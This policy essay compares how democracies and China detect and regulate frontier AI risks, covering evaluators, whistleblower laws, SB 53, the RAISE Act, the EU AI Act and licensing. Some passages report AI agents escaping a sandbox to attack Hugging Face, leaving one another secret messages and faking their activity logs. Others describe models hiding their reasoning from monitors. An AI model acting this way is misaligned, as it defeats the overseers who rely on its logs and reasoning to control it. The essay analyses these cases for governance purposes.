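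The European Union started with legal powers and is still building its expertise. Its AI Office, inside the European Commission, has had more than 125 staff, but only one of its units specialises in AI safety, while others work on research, innovation and policy. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models and, where these are not enough, evaluate a model itself. It can ask for technical access, including source code, and appoint independent experts to do the work. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. They apply to models on the European market, so they are a weak way to find out about a system that a company in San Francisco uses only internally. Access to source code is also of little use unless the Commission's staff or the experts it appoints can analyse it.

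### Testers and decision-makers in China

China has several capable laboratories and many powerful agencies, but no agency with authority over developers specialises in the risks of frontier models. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) controls online content and decides through its filing system which AI services may reach the public. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and technical standards, and the Ministry of Public Security handles cybercrime and network security. Other ministries plan investment, fund research or negotiate abroad.

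The Chinese body most like CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared in February 2025 around an AI summit in Paris. It is a network of existing institutions, with Tsinghua University as its hub. In 2025 it had no dedicated staff or budget and mainly represented China in international discussions, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. The network does not test models, although several of its members do.

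In July 2025, one of them, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, along with evaluations of Chinese and foreign models. The laboratory also used Inspect, the British institute's testing software. Another member, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), belongs to the industry ministry. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, CAICT extended its safety benchmark in February 2026 to cover deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. However, the tests it announced for the first half of 2026 cover only some of these new risks, and it has usually published results without naming the models, so readers can't tell which ones are unsafe.

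The two sides have begun to meet in a working group on AI safety, which TC260, China's main body for AI safety standards, set up in March 2026. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai laboratory, leads the group. Its vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state centre for evaluating information security. The group cannot halt a model, but its members can take what they learn back to institutions that the police and ministries listen to. Two legal scholars at Tongji University have proposed a permanent centre to assess the risks of open-source models, which they think China cannot yet track properly.

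According to the Asia Society, Chinese evaluators do not appear to have worked as closely with developers as the American centre has, or to have arranged classified testing with security agencies. The Asia Society describes China's system as fragmented by design, with agencies that check one another and a leader who has avoided putting any one of them in charge of all AI. That would give China's leaders a political reason to leave the gap open, since an agency that understood frontier AI and could command its developers would be powerful.

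| Body | Ability to test frontier models | Access to models | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (United States) | Yes, in unclassified tests | Voluntary, sometimes before release | None |
| NSA (United States) | Cyber capabilities | Voluntary, for up to 30 days | None under the June order |
| Commerce Department's export control officials (United States) | Not their specialty | None of their own | Used in June 2026 |
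| AI Security Institute (Britain) | Yes | Voluntary, often before release | None |
| AI Office (European Union) | Limited, with help from outside experts | Legal right for models on the EU market | On the EU market |
| CnAISDA (China) | Only through its members | Depends on its members | None |
| CAC (China) | Relies on technical bodies | Demands security assessments from developers | Can refuse clearance for public services |

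### Employees, journalists and courts

A developer's employees see much more of its work than official testers, who usually see only what the developer shows them. But a company can use money to discourage employees from talking. Until 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing equity they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI abandoned the practice after the journalist Kelsey Piper reported it in Vox.

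Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has forbidden retaliation against whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible manager, and large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The Act does not protect an engineer who works on something else and discovers the same problem, or anyone who goes straight to a newspaper. In the European Union, the general directive on whistleblowers has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office has a secure channel for reports.

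Journalists can still learn a lot from sources whom no statute protects. Much of what the public knows about the American centre's troubles comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. An elected government tried to keep its evaluator quiet, but this became public within weeks, and members of Congress started asking questions.

Legislatures can also do their own investigations. Kornbluh recounts that in November 2026 investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, posed as would-be attackers and got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce workable plans for violent attacks. Because they used public chatbots, the investigators did not need the companies' permission, but they also could not learn anything about unreleased models. Three members of the House, Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, have proposed a bill that would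 make developers report safety incidents. Government-assigned testers would also have to examine a model before its developer released it or started using it widely in-house.

Courts can force a company to hand over documents, but they are slow, and companies can resist. The California Attorney General, for example, complained about redacted answers to subpoenas. In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever testified in October 2025 about a 52-page memo on Sam Altman's leadership that he had written for the board two years earlier. Evidence that arrives after two years can settle who was to blame, but developers may have released several generations of models in the meantime.

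### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic's announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

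OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

These arrangements address the main weakness of outside testing, because someone working inside the company can notice a problem that nobody thought to test for. But METR is there because Anthropic invited it, whereas a bank examiner is a state employee whom the bank can't remove. In Bovens's terms, the evaluators can ask questions and pass judgement, but the only consequence they can impose is bad publicity. Outside readers also can't tell whether a redaction hides an embarrassing fact or something the company has good reason to keep secret, such as a security flaw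 or a valuable training method.

Making evaluators' findings public also requires a press that can print them and a government that lets the evaluators keep working afterwards. An authoritarian state could quickly put evaluators in its laboratories, but they would probably report to the state and not to the public.

### What an autocrat does not hear

An authoritarian government may know its citizens' movements, purchases and messages and still be badly informed about its own officials. Officials whose promotion depends on good results have a reason to hide bad ones, and so do their superiors, who will share the blame. Democracies have officials like this too, but their leaders can also learn about failures from newspapers, opposition politicians and lawsuits, most of which censorship removes as sources in authoritarian states.

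A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that news of a dangerous test result has to pass through five levels of officials, and that each passes on bad news 80% of the time. The chance that it reaches the top is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

Now add a free press with an independent 30% chance of finding the story. The ruler stays ignorant only if both channels fail, so the chance of hearing the news rises to

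1 − (0.67 × 0.70) ≈ 0.53

Fear of exposure may also make officials more honest. If each of five levels passes on bad news 90% of the time, 59% of it reaches the top, and a press that uncovers 30% of the rest raises the total to about 71%. These numbers are invented, and a newspaper's chance of discovering a secret experiment in an AI lab may be far below 30%. Still, the press can be useful to a ruler even when it uncovers little, because officials cannot know in advance which stories it will find.

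*Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin, 2009) uses this benefit to explain why some dictators tolerate a partly free press. In the paper's model, a dictator needs competent bureaucrats but cannot directly observe how well they work. Free media reveal this, so the dictator can reward good officials and punish bad ones. But free media also show citizens how bad the government is and can help them overthrow it. A dictator with plenty of oil can live on the revenue without a good bureaucracy and has little reason to take that risk, while one without oil depends on a productive economy and may accept it. In the paper's data, which cover many countries over time, media are less free where there is more oil, particularly in non-democratic countries.

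The theory suggests that a ruler who wants competent supervision of AI should let journalists investigate unsafe laboratories, at least as long as their reporting doesn't implicate the ruler. The theory fits the oil-rich Gulf monarchies better than China, which depends on its officials to keep the economy growing but still censors heavily, so oil is clearly not the only factor. A party that fears protest more than bad administration may prefer secret internal reports, even though these have to come from the officials themselves.

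*Spirals of Delusion* (2022), by the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, argues that AI could make the problem worse, even though it lets the ruler bypass the officials and analyse the data directly. Machine learning finds patterns in whatever data it gets, and in a censored country the data already leave out what people are afraid to say. A model trained on them will tend to confirm the ruler's assumptions. The government then acts on those assumptions and punishes people who contradict them, which distorts the next round of data even more. *Spirals of Delusion* argues that democracies have feedback problems too, since algorithms can amplify polarisation, but that they keep more independent ways of noticing an error.

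Their argument is about governing a society, so it applies less directly to inspecting a laboratory, where a model's score on a hacking test does not depend on what citizens dare to write online. The argument applies again when someone must summarise a thousand such results for a leader who has already announced that the country's AI is safe. It is also a prediction about mechanisms. The measured evidence on whether autocracies conceal more dangers comes from other fields, such as mining and epidemics.

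### Inspection without a court order

The case for the authoritarian state is that it can obtain information without waiting for anyone to volunteer it. Regulations from 2018 allow the Chinese police to enter internet companies' premises, inspect their machine rooms and copy relevant information without a judge's approval. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support intelligence work. An American developer can decline to join a voluntary testing scheme, or contest a subpoena in court for months, at much less risk than a Chinese developer would face for trying the same.

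Information that the censors do want can also travel upwards fast. Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo's Standing Committee and Xi Jinping's chief of staff, has a senior role in the party commission above the CAC, so the Asia Society expects the CAC's warnings about AI to reach the leadership quickly. Chinese agencies responded promptly and publicly to the spread of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The industry ministry's vulnerability database issued a warning on 5 February 2026, the cybersecurity emergency team followed in mid-March, and a week later the Ministry of State Security published a guide to using the agent safely. But OpenClaw came from abroad, so bad news about it was probably easier to publish than news of an accident at a national champion would be.

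Even so, a right to inspect does not guarantee that the state will find out what developers are doing. The National Data Administration, which is supposed to make companies share more of their data, has reportedly met resistance just trying to list what data they hold. Companies that can't refuse openly can still delay, give misleading descriptions or hand over masses of irrelevant files. An inspector would need to know a good deal about frontier models to notice, and China has not put people with that knowledge in an agency with authority over the developers. Inspection without a warrant is probably a real advantage in catching ordinary breaches, such as an unregistered service or a missing filter, but it is less clear that it helps to find a dangerous capability that the company itself may have overlooked.

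### Models that are harder to monitor

Full access and skilled staff may still not be enough. Evaluators rely partly on the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which can reveal an intention that the final answer does not. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that this reasoning is becoming a less dependable source. Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute does not think other methods can fully replace reading a model's reasoning yet.

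The difficulty does not depend on the law or on officials' honesty. A Chinese police inspector with the right to enter any machine room would face it, and so would METR staff working in Anthropic's offices.

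## Making and enforcing rules in democracies

A government that has discovered a danger still needs a rule that lets it act, and in a democracy many people have a say in whether that rule exists. The American public seems to want such a rule. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to allow time for safeguards. In another poll, 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". The 86% is the most impressive figure because that question mentioned a drawback. But people give up nothing by answering a poll, and those who want AI regulation may still vote on wages or healthcare.

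Congress has passed no comprehensive law on AI. Before a public worry becomes an enforced rule, politicians have to take it up, a legislature has to pass a bill, and usually a president or governor has to sign it. An agency must then fill in the details and look for violations, and a court may have to decide whether the rule is valid. Political scientists call a stage at which one actor can block the process a veto point. George Tsebelis argues in *Veto Players* (2002) that policy becomes harder to change as more actors have to agree and as their aims grow further apart. Most federal bills need a majority in the House, in practice 60 of the 100 senators, and the president's signature.

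Opponents of a bill can often weaken it without defeating it, because its sponsors will make concessions to get it past the next veto point. California's attempts to regulate frontier AI have been both weakened and defeated.

### How California got its law

In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, the bill would have required frontier developers to determine whether their products could cause mass death or cripple public infrastructure, undergo annual outside audits and maintain a kill switch. OpenAI's leaders opposed it, and eight Californian members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical". The legislature passed it anyway, but Newsom vetoed it that September. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*,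 he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

Newsom then asked a group of experts for recommendations, and Wiener returned with a narrower bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Its sponsors narrowed it further during the legislative process to meet opponents' concerns, and an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the changes.

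| Provision | Earlier version of SB 53 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Compulsory from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Annual revenue of a "large" developer | Above $100 million | Above $500 million |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Updating the definition of a covered developer | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, on a state department's advice |
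| Certain types of safety incident | Reportable without actual harm | Reportable only if harm results |

The state senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025)), and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Anthropic had supported the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, had opposed it. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the bill's weakening to industry lobbying. Some of the changes have another explanation. A higher revenue threshold, for example, spares smaller companies a lot of paperwork. The lower penalty is harder to explain this way because it applies only to large developers.

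### What SB 53 requires

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

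The developer writes its own framework, which must address ten topics, but the state does not decide how safe a model has to be. A developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its framework or makes materially false statements about it. One advantage is that officials do not need to be experts before the law can take effect. But the law could reward vague frameworks, because a developer that promises less can comply more easily.

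The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) notes. The smallest company that counts as large earns that much in under 18 hours. If a company had a 15% chance of punishment, the expected fine for one violation would be at most $150,000, so a violation that saved it more than that would still be profitable. Several violations would cost more, and a public lawsuit would damage the company's reputation, but the fine alone is unlikely to change the plans of a company that spends billions on training.

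### The first year of enforcement

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the July attack on Hugging Face was its first serious test. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an Office of Emergency Services official said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls. It applies only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

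KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the wording excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behavior in question. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and Mission Local reports that the agents also left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception the test was not designed to elicit. The state could still reply that this did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. Whether the law covers the incident is arguable, and the agency chose the reading that left it with nothing to review.

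SB 53 can reasonably be defended as a first step. Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may entrench bad policies but late ones may leave people unprotected. They present SB 53 as a solution because it lets companies design their own precautions while giving the government evidence to check them and write better laws. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, also considers compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can (*Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

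If the purpose is to gather evidence, however, missing the Hugging Face attack was a serious failure. The public learned of it because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. Even when a developer reports an incident, the report is exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised, aggregated information once a year, starting in 2027. Singer and colleagues themselves conclude that the state must ensure developers report enough about serious incidents.

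In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, apparently the first public allegation of a breach. OpenAI replied that it was complying with the law and that its own framework was ambiguously worded. Fortune (2026) reported that state officials would not confirm or deny that they were investigating. At the August hearing the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have followed by early December, and the attorney general's suit against OpenAI relies on older laws about unfair competition and public nuisance.

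Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is defending his own bill, and nobody can know whether an annual audit would have found the weak sandbox in time. But in August OpenAI also asked California to strengthen the AI law that the company had once fought (The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

On 7 December, legislators introduced several tougher bills. One of them, SB 27, would limit the computing power that developers devote to AI research and require minimum spending on safety, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that endorses the bill. Another, SB 11, would impose a moratorium. Lawmakers also want to station independent safety auditors inside the leading companies, as PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports. These bills face the same veto points as SB 1047 did, but under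 a new governor, since Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

### New York, Illinois and federal pre-emption

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, used the threat of a veto to similar effect. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. When Hochul signed it in December, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and announced that legislators had agreed to amend it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). The amendments, signed in March 2026, brought the act close to SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, they also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

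New York still requires more than California. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days unless someone is in imminent danger. New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, also gets broad authority to write rules, so it can respond to new risks without sending every change through the legislature. California removed a similar power from SB 53. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet.

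In mid-2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law. Its SB 315 requires large developers to undergo independent audits, a requirement advocates had failed to get in California and New York (MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*). A few states may be enough to set a national standard. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate, because that is easier than maintaining several. OpenAI has endorsed this route, which it calls "reverse federalism".

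Congress could end the differences between state AI laws through pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Supporters argue that a developer cannot sensibly follow 50 different sets of rules for one model. Opponents object that Congress has not agreed on rules of its own, so pre-emption might leave the country with none. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

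President Trump then tried to act alone, ordering federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)). A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so government lawyers have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an act of Congress. KPMG (2026) still considered the outcome unclear in August. Veto points usually obstruct regulation, but here they protected it, because opponents of the state laws also needed Congress to act and could not get it to do so.

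### A pledge and an export ban

Trump has opposed federal AI legislation. In September 2026 the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, called consensus on it "elusive" and said that technical progress had made the House's earlier proposals obsolete. The administration turned to voluntary promises instead. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The commitment is also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

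The one-page agreement calls for four layers of controls and auditing. The companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems, bring in outside evaluators, and have an independent board committee review progress. The White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The agreement vaguely mentions future "laws or regulations", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

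Voluntary commitments can acquire some force over time. The law firm Venable's *New EO on AI, Innovation, and Security* (2026) predicted that the voluntary testing scheme in the June executive order would become a market expectation for developers, and the same might happen with the Joint Commitment. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can also sue a company that misleads customers about what it does. The morning after the signing, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, revealed an investigation into several signatories. Days later, Trump appointed him to a task force that manages the government's relations with the same companies. Austin suspects that the administration wants to hold the investigation as a threat against companies that slow down, which would make it a poor tool for safety.

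OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also setting up their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate incident reporting and testing before release. They are modeling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. Austin points out that the brokers' body works because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it, and that the AI companies' version has no such supervisor.

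The export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show how fast the American executive can act without Congress. The Commerce Department imposed the controls on 12 June and lifted them 18 days later, on 30 June, after reviewing national security concerns, according to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). California took almost two years to get from the introduction of SB 1047 to a working law, and that law could not have stopped Fable's release.

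*Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the government never told Anthropic why it had restricted the company's models. The restrictions also followed a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, so outsiders cannot rule out a political motive. If the models were dangerous, other developers did not learn which danger to avoid, and if they were safe, Anthropic lost 18 days of business without good reason. The order shows that the state can stop a developer, but it is poor evidence that a democracy can do so through rules that apply to everyone.

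### The European Union

The European Union has passed stronger legislation than any American state. Its AI Act became law in 2024, three years after the European Commission proposed it. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document how the models work, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a policy on copyright. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk.

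Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the developer to restrict a model in the European market or withdraw it.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act's rules for general-purpose models (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main thresholds | 10²⁶ operations; full duties above $500 million in revenue | $500 million in revenue for large developers | 10²⁵ operations for presumed systemic risk |
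| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| Enforceable from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |

For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum European fine is €600 million, several hundred times the maximum for one violation in California. A fine of that size could influence a board's decision. The rules differ less than the penalties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should have to adopt and publish safety frameworks, even while the US federal government opposes state regulation.

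The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or withdrawn a model in its first four months with these powers. Big European investigations often take years, so it is too early to tell much about how the Commission will use them. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so its influence depends on their wanting access to the European market. A company that wants to sell to some 450 million people has a strong reason to comply, but it can also keep a model out of Europe, as Meta did with one of its Llama models in 2024. That protects Europeans from the risks of using the model but doesn't make it any safer elsewhere.

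European legislators have also delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. It left the duties on frontier models in place. The amendment came into force on 27 July, according to the *National Law Review*, six days before the original deadline. Supporters argued, correctly, that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. But a delay also rewards companies that have put off preparing, and it may encourage them to ask for another.

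The same amendment added a ban on "nudification" apps, which use AI to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, and on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, about eleven months after xAI's chatbot Grok caused an outcry by producing large numbers of such images. Congress has also acted quickly on this subject. In 2025 the House voted 409 to 2 for the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones.

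These bans had to pass the same veto points as broader AI laws, but the prohibited act is easy to describe, its victims are easy to identify, and few companies want to defend it in public. Rules for frontier models mostly concern harms that have not happened yet, experts disagree about how to define those harms, and wealthy companies pay the cost of the rules. How quickly a democracy passes rules therefore depends on how many people with access to a veto point have a reason to use it.

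### Money and the midterm elections

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers the regulators or lawmakers who oversee it, and campaign money is one way to attempt this. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Both figures date from early in the campaign and leave out other donors.

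The newsletter Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's campaign groups, which spent more, did poorly in the November midterms, while groups favouring AI safety did well. It also judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and most of the candidates who benefited would probably have won whatever their position on AI. The results are stronger evidence that industry money cannot overcome a national swing than that voters punished the candidates it supported.

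Political spending can also influence legislation without changing who wins elections. A legislator who expects an expensive campaign against anyone who sponsors an AI bill may decide to sponsor something else, and election results would not show that influence. The industry is also not always united. Mission Local reports that Wiener, who wrote both California bills, received hundreds of thousands of dollars in support from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI in his campaign for Congress. Those employees may sincerely want regulation, but a legislator who depends on their donations still has a reason to consider which rules they would accept.

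People also move between the industry and its overseers. *Trust but Verify* advises California on how to apply SB 53. One of its authors now works for the state office that receives the incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an outside adviser has joined OpenAI. Such moves are hard to avoid in a small field and do not show that anyone's advice was biased.

Capture is therefore a plausible explanation for the gap between the polls and the statutes, but not the only one. Newsom feared driving AI companies out of California, and two members of Congress preferred federal rules to state ones. All three could have held these views without bribes or donations. The strongest evidence for capture is in the details of the laws. In both California and New York, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell by 90% between an earlier version and the final one, which mainly benefited the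 companies the penalty was meant to deter.

### Elections and lawsuits as a second route

The midterms may still matter a great deal. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda in 2027, with hearings and subpoenas. Committees can hold hearings without Trump's agreement. Transformer considers strong legislation much more likely than before, but still dependent on his signature. According to Bloomberg, Trump told foreign leaders in November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

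Lawsuits bypass the legislature because a plaintiff can ask a judge to apply an existing law. California's attorney general announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The attorney general sued in November, about four months after the attack. That was slower than the Fable order but much faster than passing a new statute.

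On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. The groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity. A judge seems unlikely to halt a whole industry under a general consumer statute. A narrower order seems more plausible, such as one requiring a particular safeguard during testing.

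A lawsuit can affect a developer even before a court decides it. Duball reports that Anthropic, in the prospectus for its stock market flotation, warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots. Investors who take the warning seriously have a reason to ask how the company contains its agents. But a lawsuit usually follows an incident, and no plaintiff reached a judge until months after the Hugging Face attack had ended.

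### What Waymo's permit changes

California can act much faster where a company needs a permit. On 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept carrying passengers on city streets, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

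The state had dealt with another robotaxi company, Cruise, in a similar way. In October 2023 one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Three weeks later the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits, partly because it believed Cruise had withheld footage of the accident. Cruise disputed this at the time but later admitted giving federal investigators a false report.

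Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services could not treat the Hugging Face attack as reportable unless it met a statutory definition that mostly requires death, injury or enormous damage. Waymo's regulator, by contrast, could respond to a near miss without a new law and without first proving in court that anyone had suffered harm. It could also restrict one activity and leave the rest of the business running, which is more proportionate than a ban. A permit brings two of the four steps of constraint, deciding and enforcing, closer together, because the company has already accepted that it may operate only on the state's conditions.

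Permits also help regulators detect problems, because a company whose product depends on the regulator's trust has much more to lose by hiding evidence. An AI developer that conceals an incident from California risks a penalty of $1 million, if the attorney general finds out and wins. Cruise lost its right to operate after withholding evidence from its regulator. With permits, regulators can therefore learn more without hiring more inspectors.

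There are serious arguments against licensing frontier models in the same way. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that also holds on freeways, a ban there could cause more injuries than it prevents, because people would go back to driving themselves. People tend to blame regulators for accidents they allowed but not for benefits they delayed, so an AI licensing agency might be too cautious. Large companies could also afford the application more easily than new ones, and might help write conditions that their rivals could not meet.

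The comparison with cars also has limits. An official can see that a car has entered a closed road, but few agencies have the expertise to decide whether a model is safe to release. The state can recall a fleet of cars, but nobody can recall a model once its developer has put it online for anyone to download. Requiring permission before release is therefore more valuable for AI, but granting it by mistake is also more harmful.

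A licensing law would not need the secrecy of the Fable order. Congress or a state could publish the conditions, require the agency to give reasons, and let the developer appeal to a court. In an emergency, the agency could still suspend a licence at once and defend its decision afterwards. Legislators would have to overcome the veto points only once, when they created the licence, instead of after every incident.

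They would also have to decide which activity needs the licence. Waymo's cars became a public danger when they went onto public roads, so it makes sense to license driving. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before the company had released the newest of the models involved. A licence that applied only to public release would have given California no more power over that test than SB 53 did. A licence that covered training and internal testing would require officials to know about models before the developer announces them.

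## Commanding developers in an authoritarian state: China

China already requires something close to the licence that American legislators are still debating. A company needs clearance from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before it can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. The CAC and six other agencies did not need a vote in the legislature to set up this system, which they created by regulation in 2023, less than nine months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. But the regulation exempts research that a company does not offer to the public, so a Chinese developer could run a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack without asking the CAC first.

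### How a model reaches the public

Duan (2026), in *China AI Note*, lists the binding rules in force, which include general laws on cybersecurity and data as well as regulations on recommendation algorithms and AI-generated media. A developer goes through the process in roughly this order:

1. It files its algorithm with the CAC, describing what the algorithm does and what the risks are. Since 2022 this has applied to services that could influence public opinion or "mobilise society".
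2. It assesses the model against a standard written by TC260, the standards committee.
3. It sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, which runs its own checks and passes the application to the national CAC. A successful model gets a filing number. A company that builds a product on somebody else's approved model needs only a simpler local registration.
4. It labels what the model generates. Since September 2025, AI-generated text, images, sound and video have needed a visible notice, hidden metadata or both.
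5. After release, officials can inspect the company, order corrections, fine it or have its app removed from app stores.

The CAC had cleared 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024 and more than 700 by the end of 2025, so the process has not stopped many companies for long.

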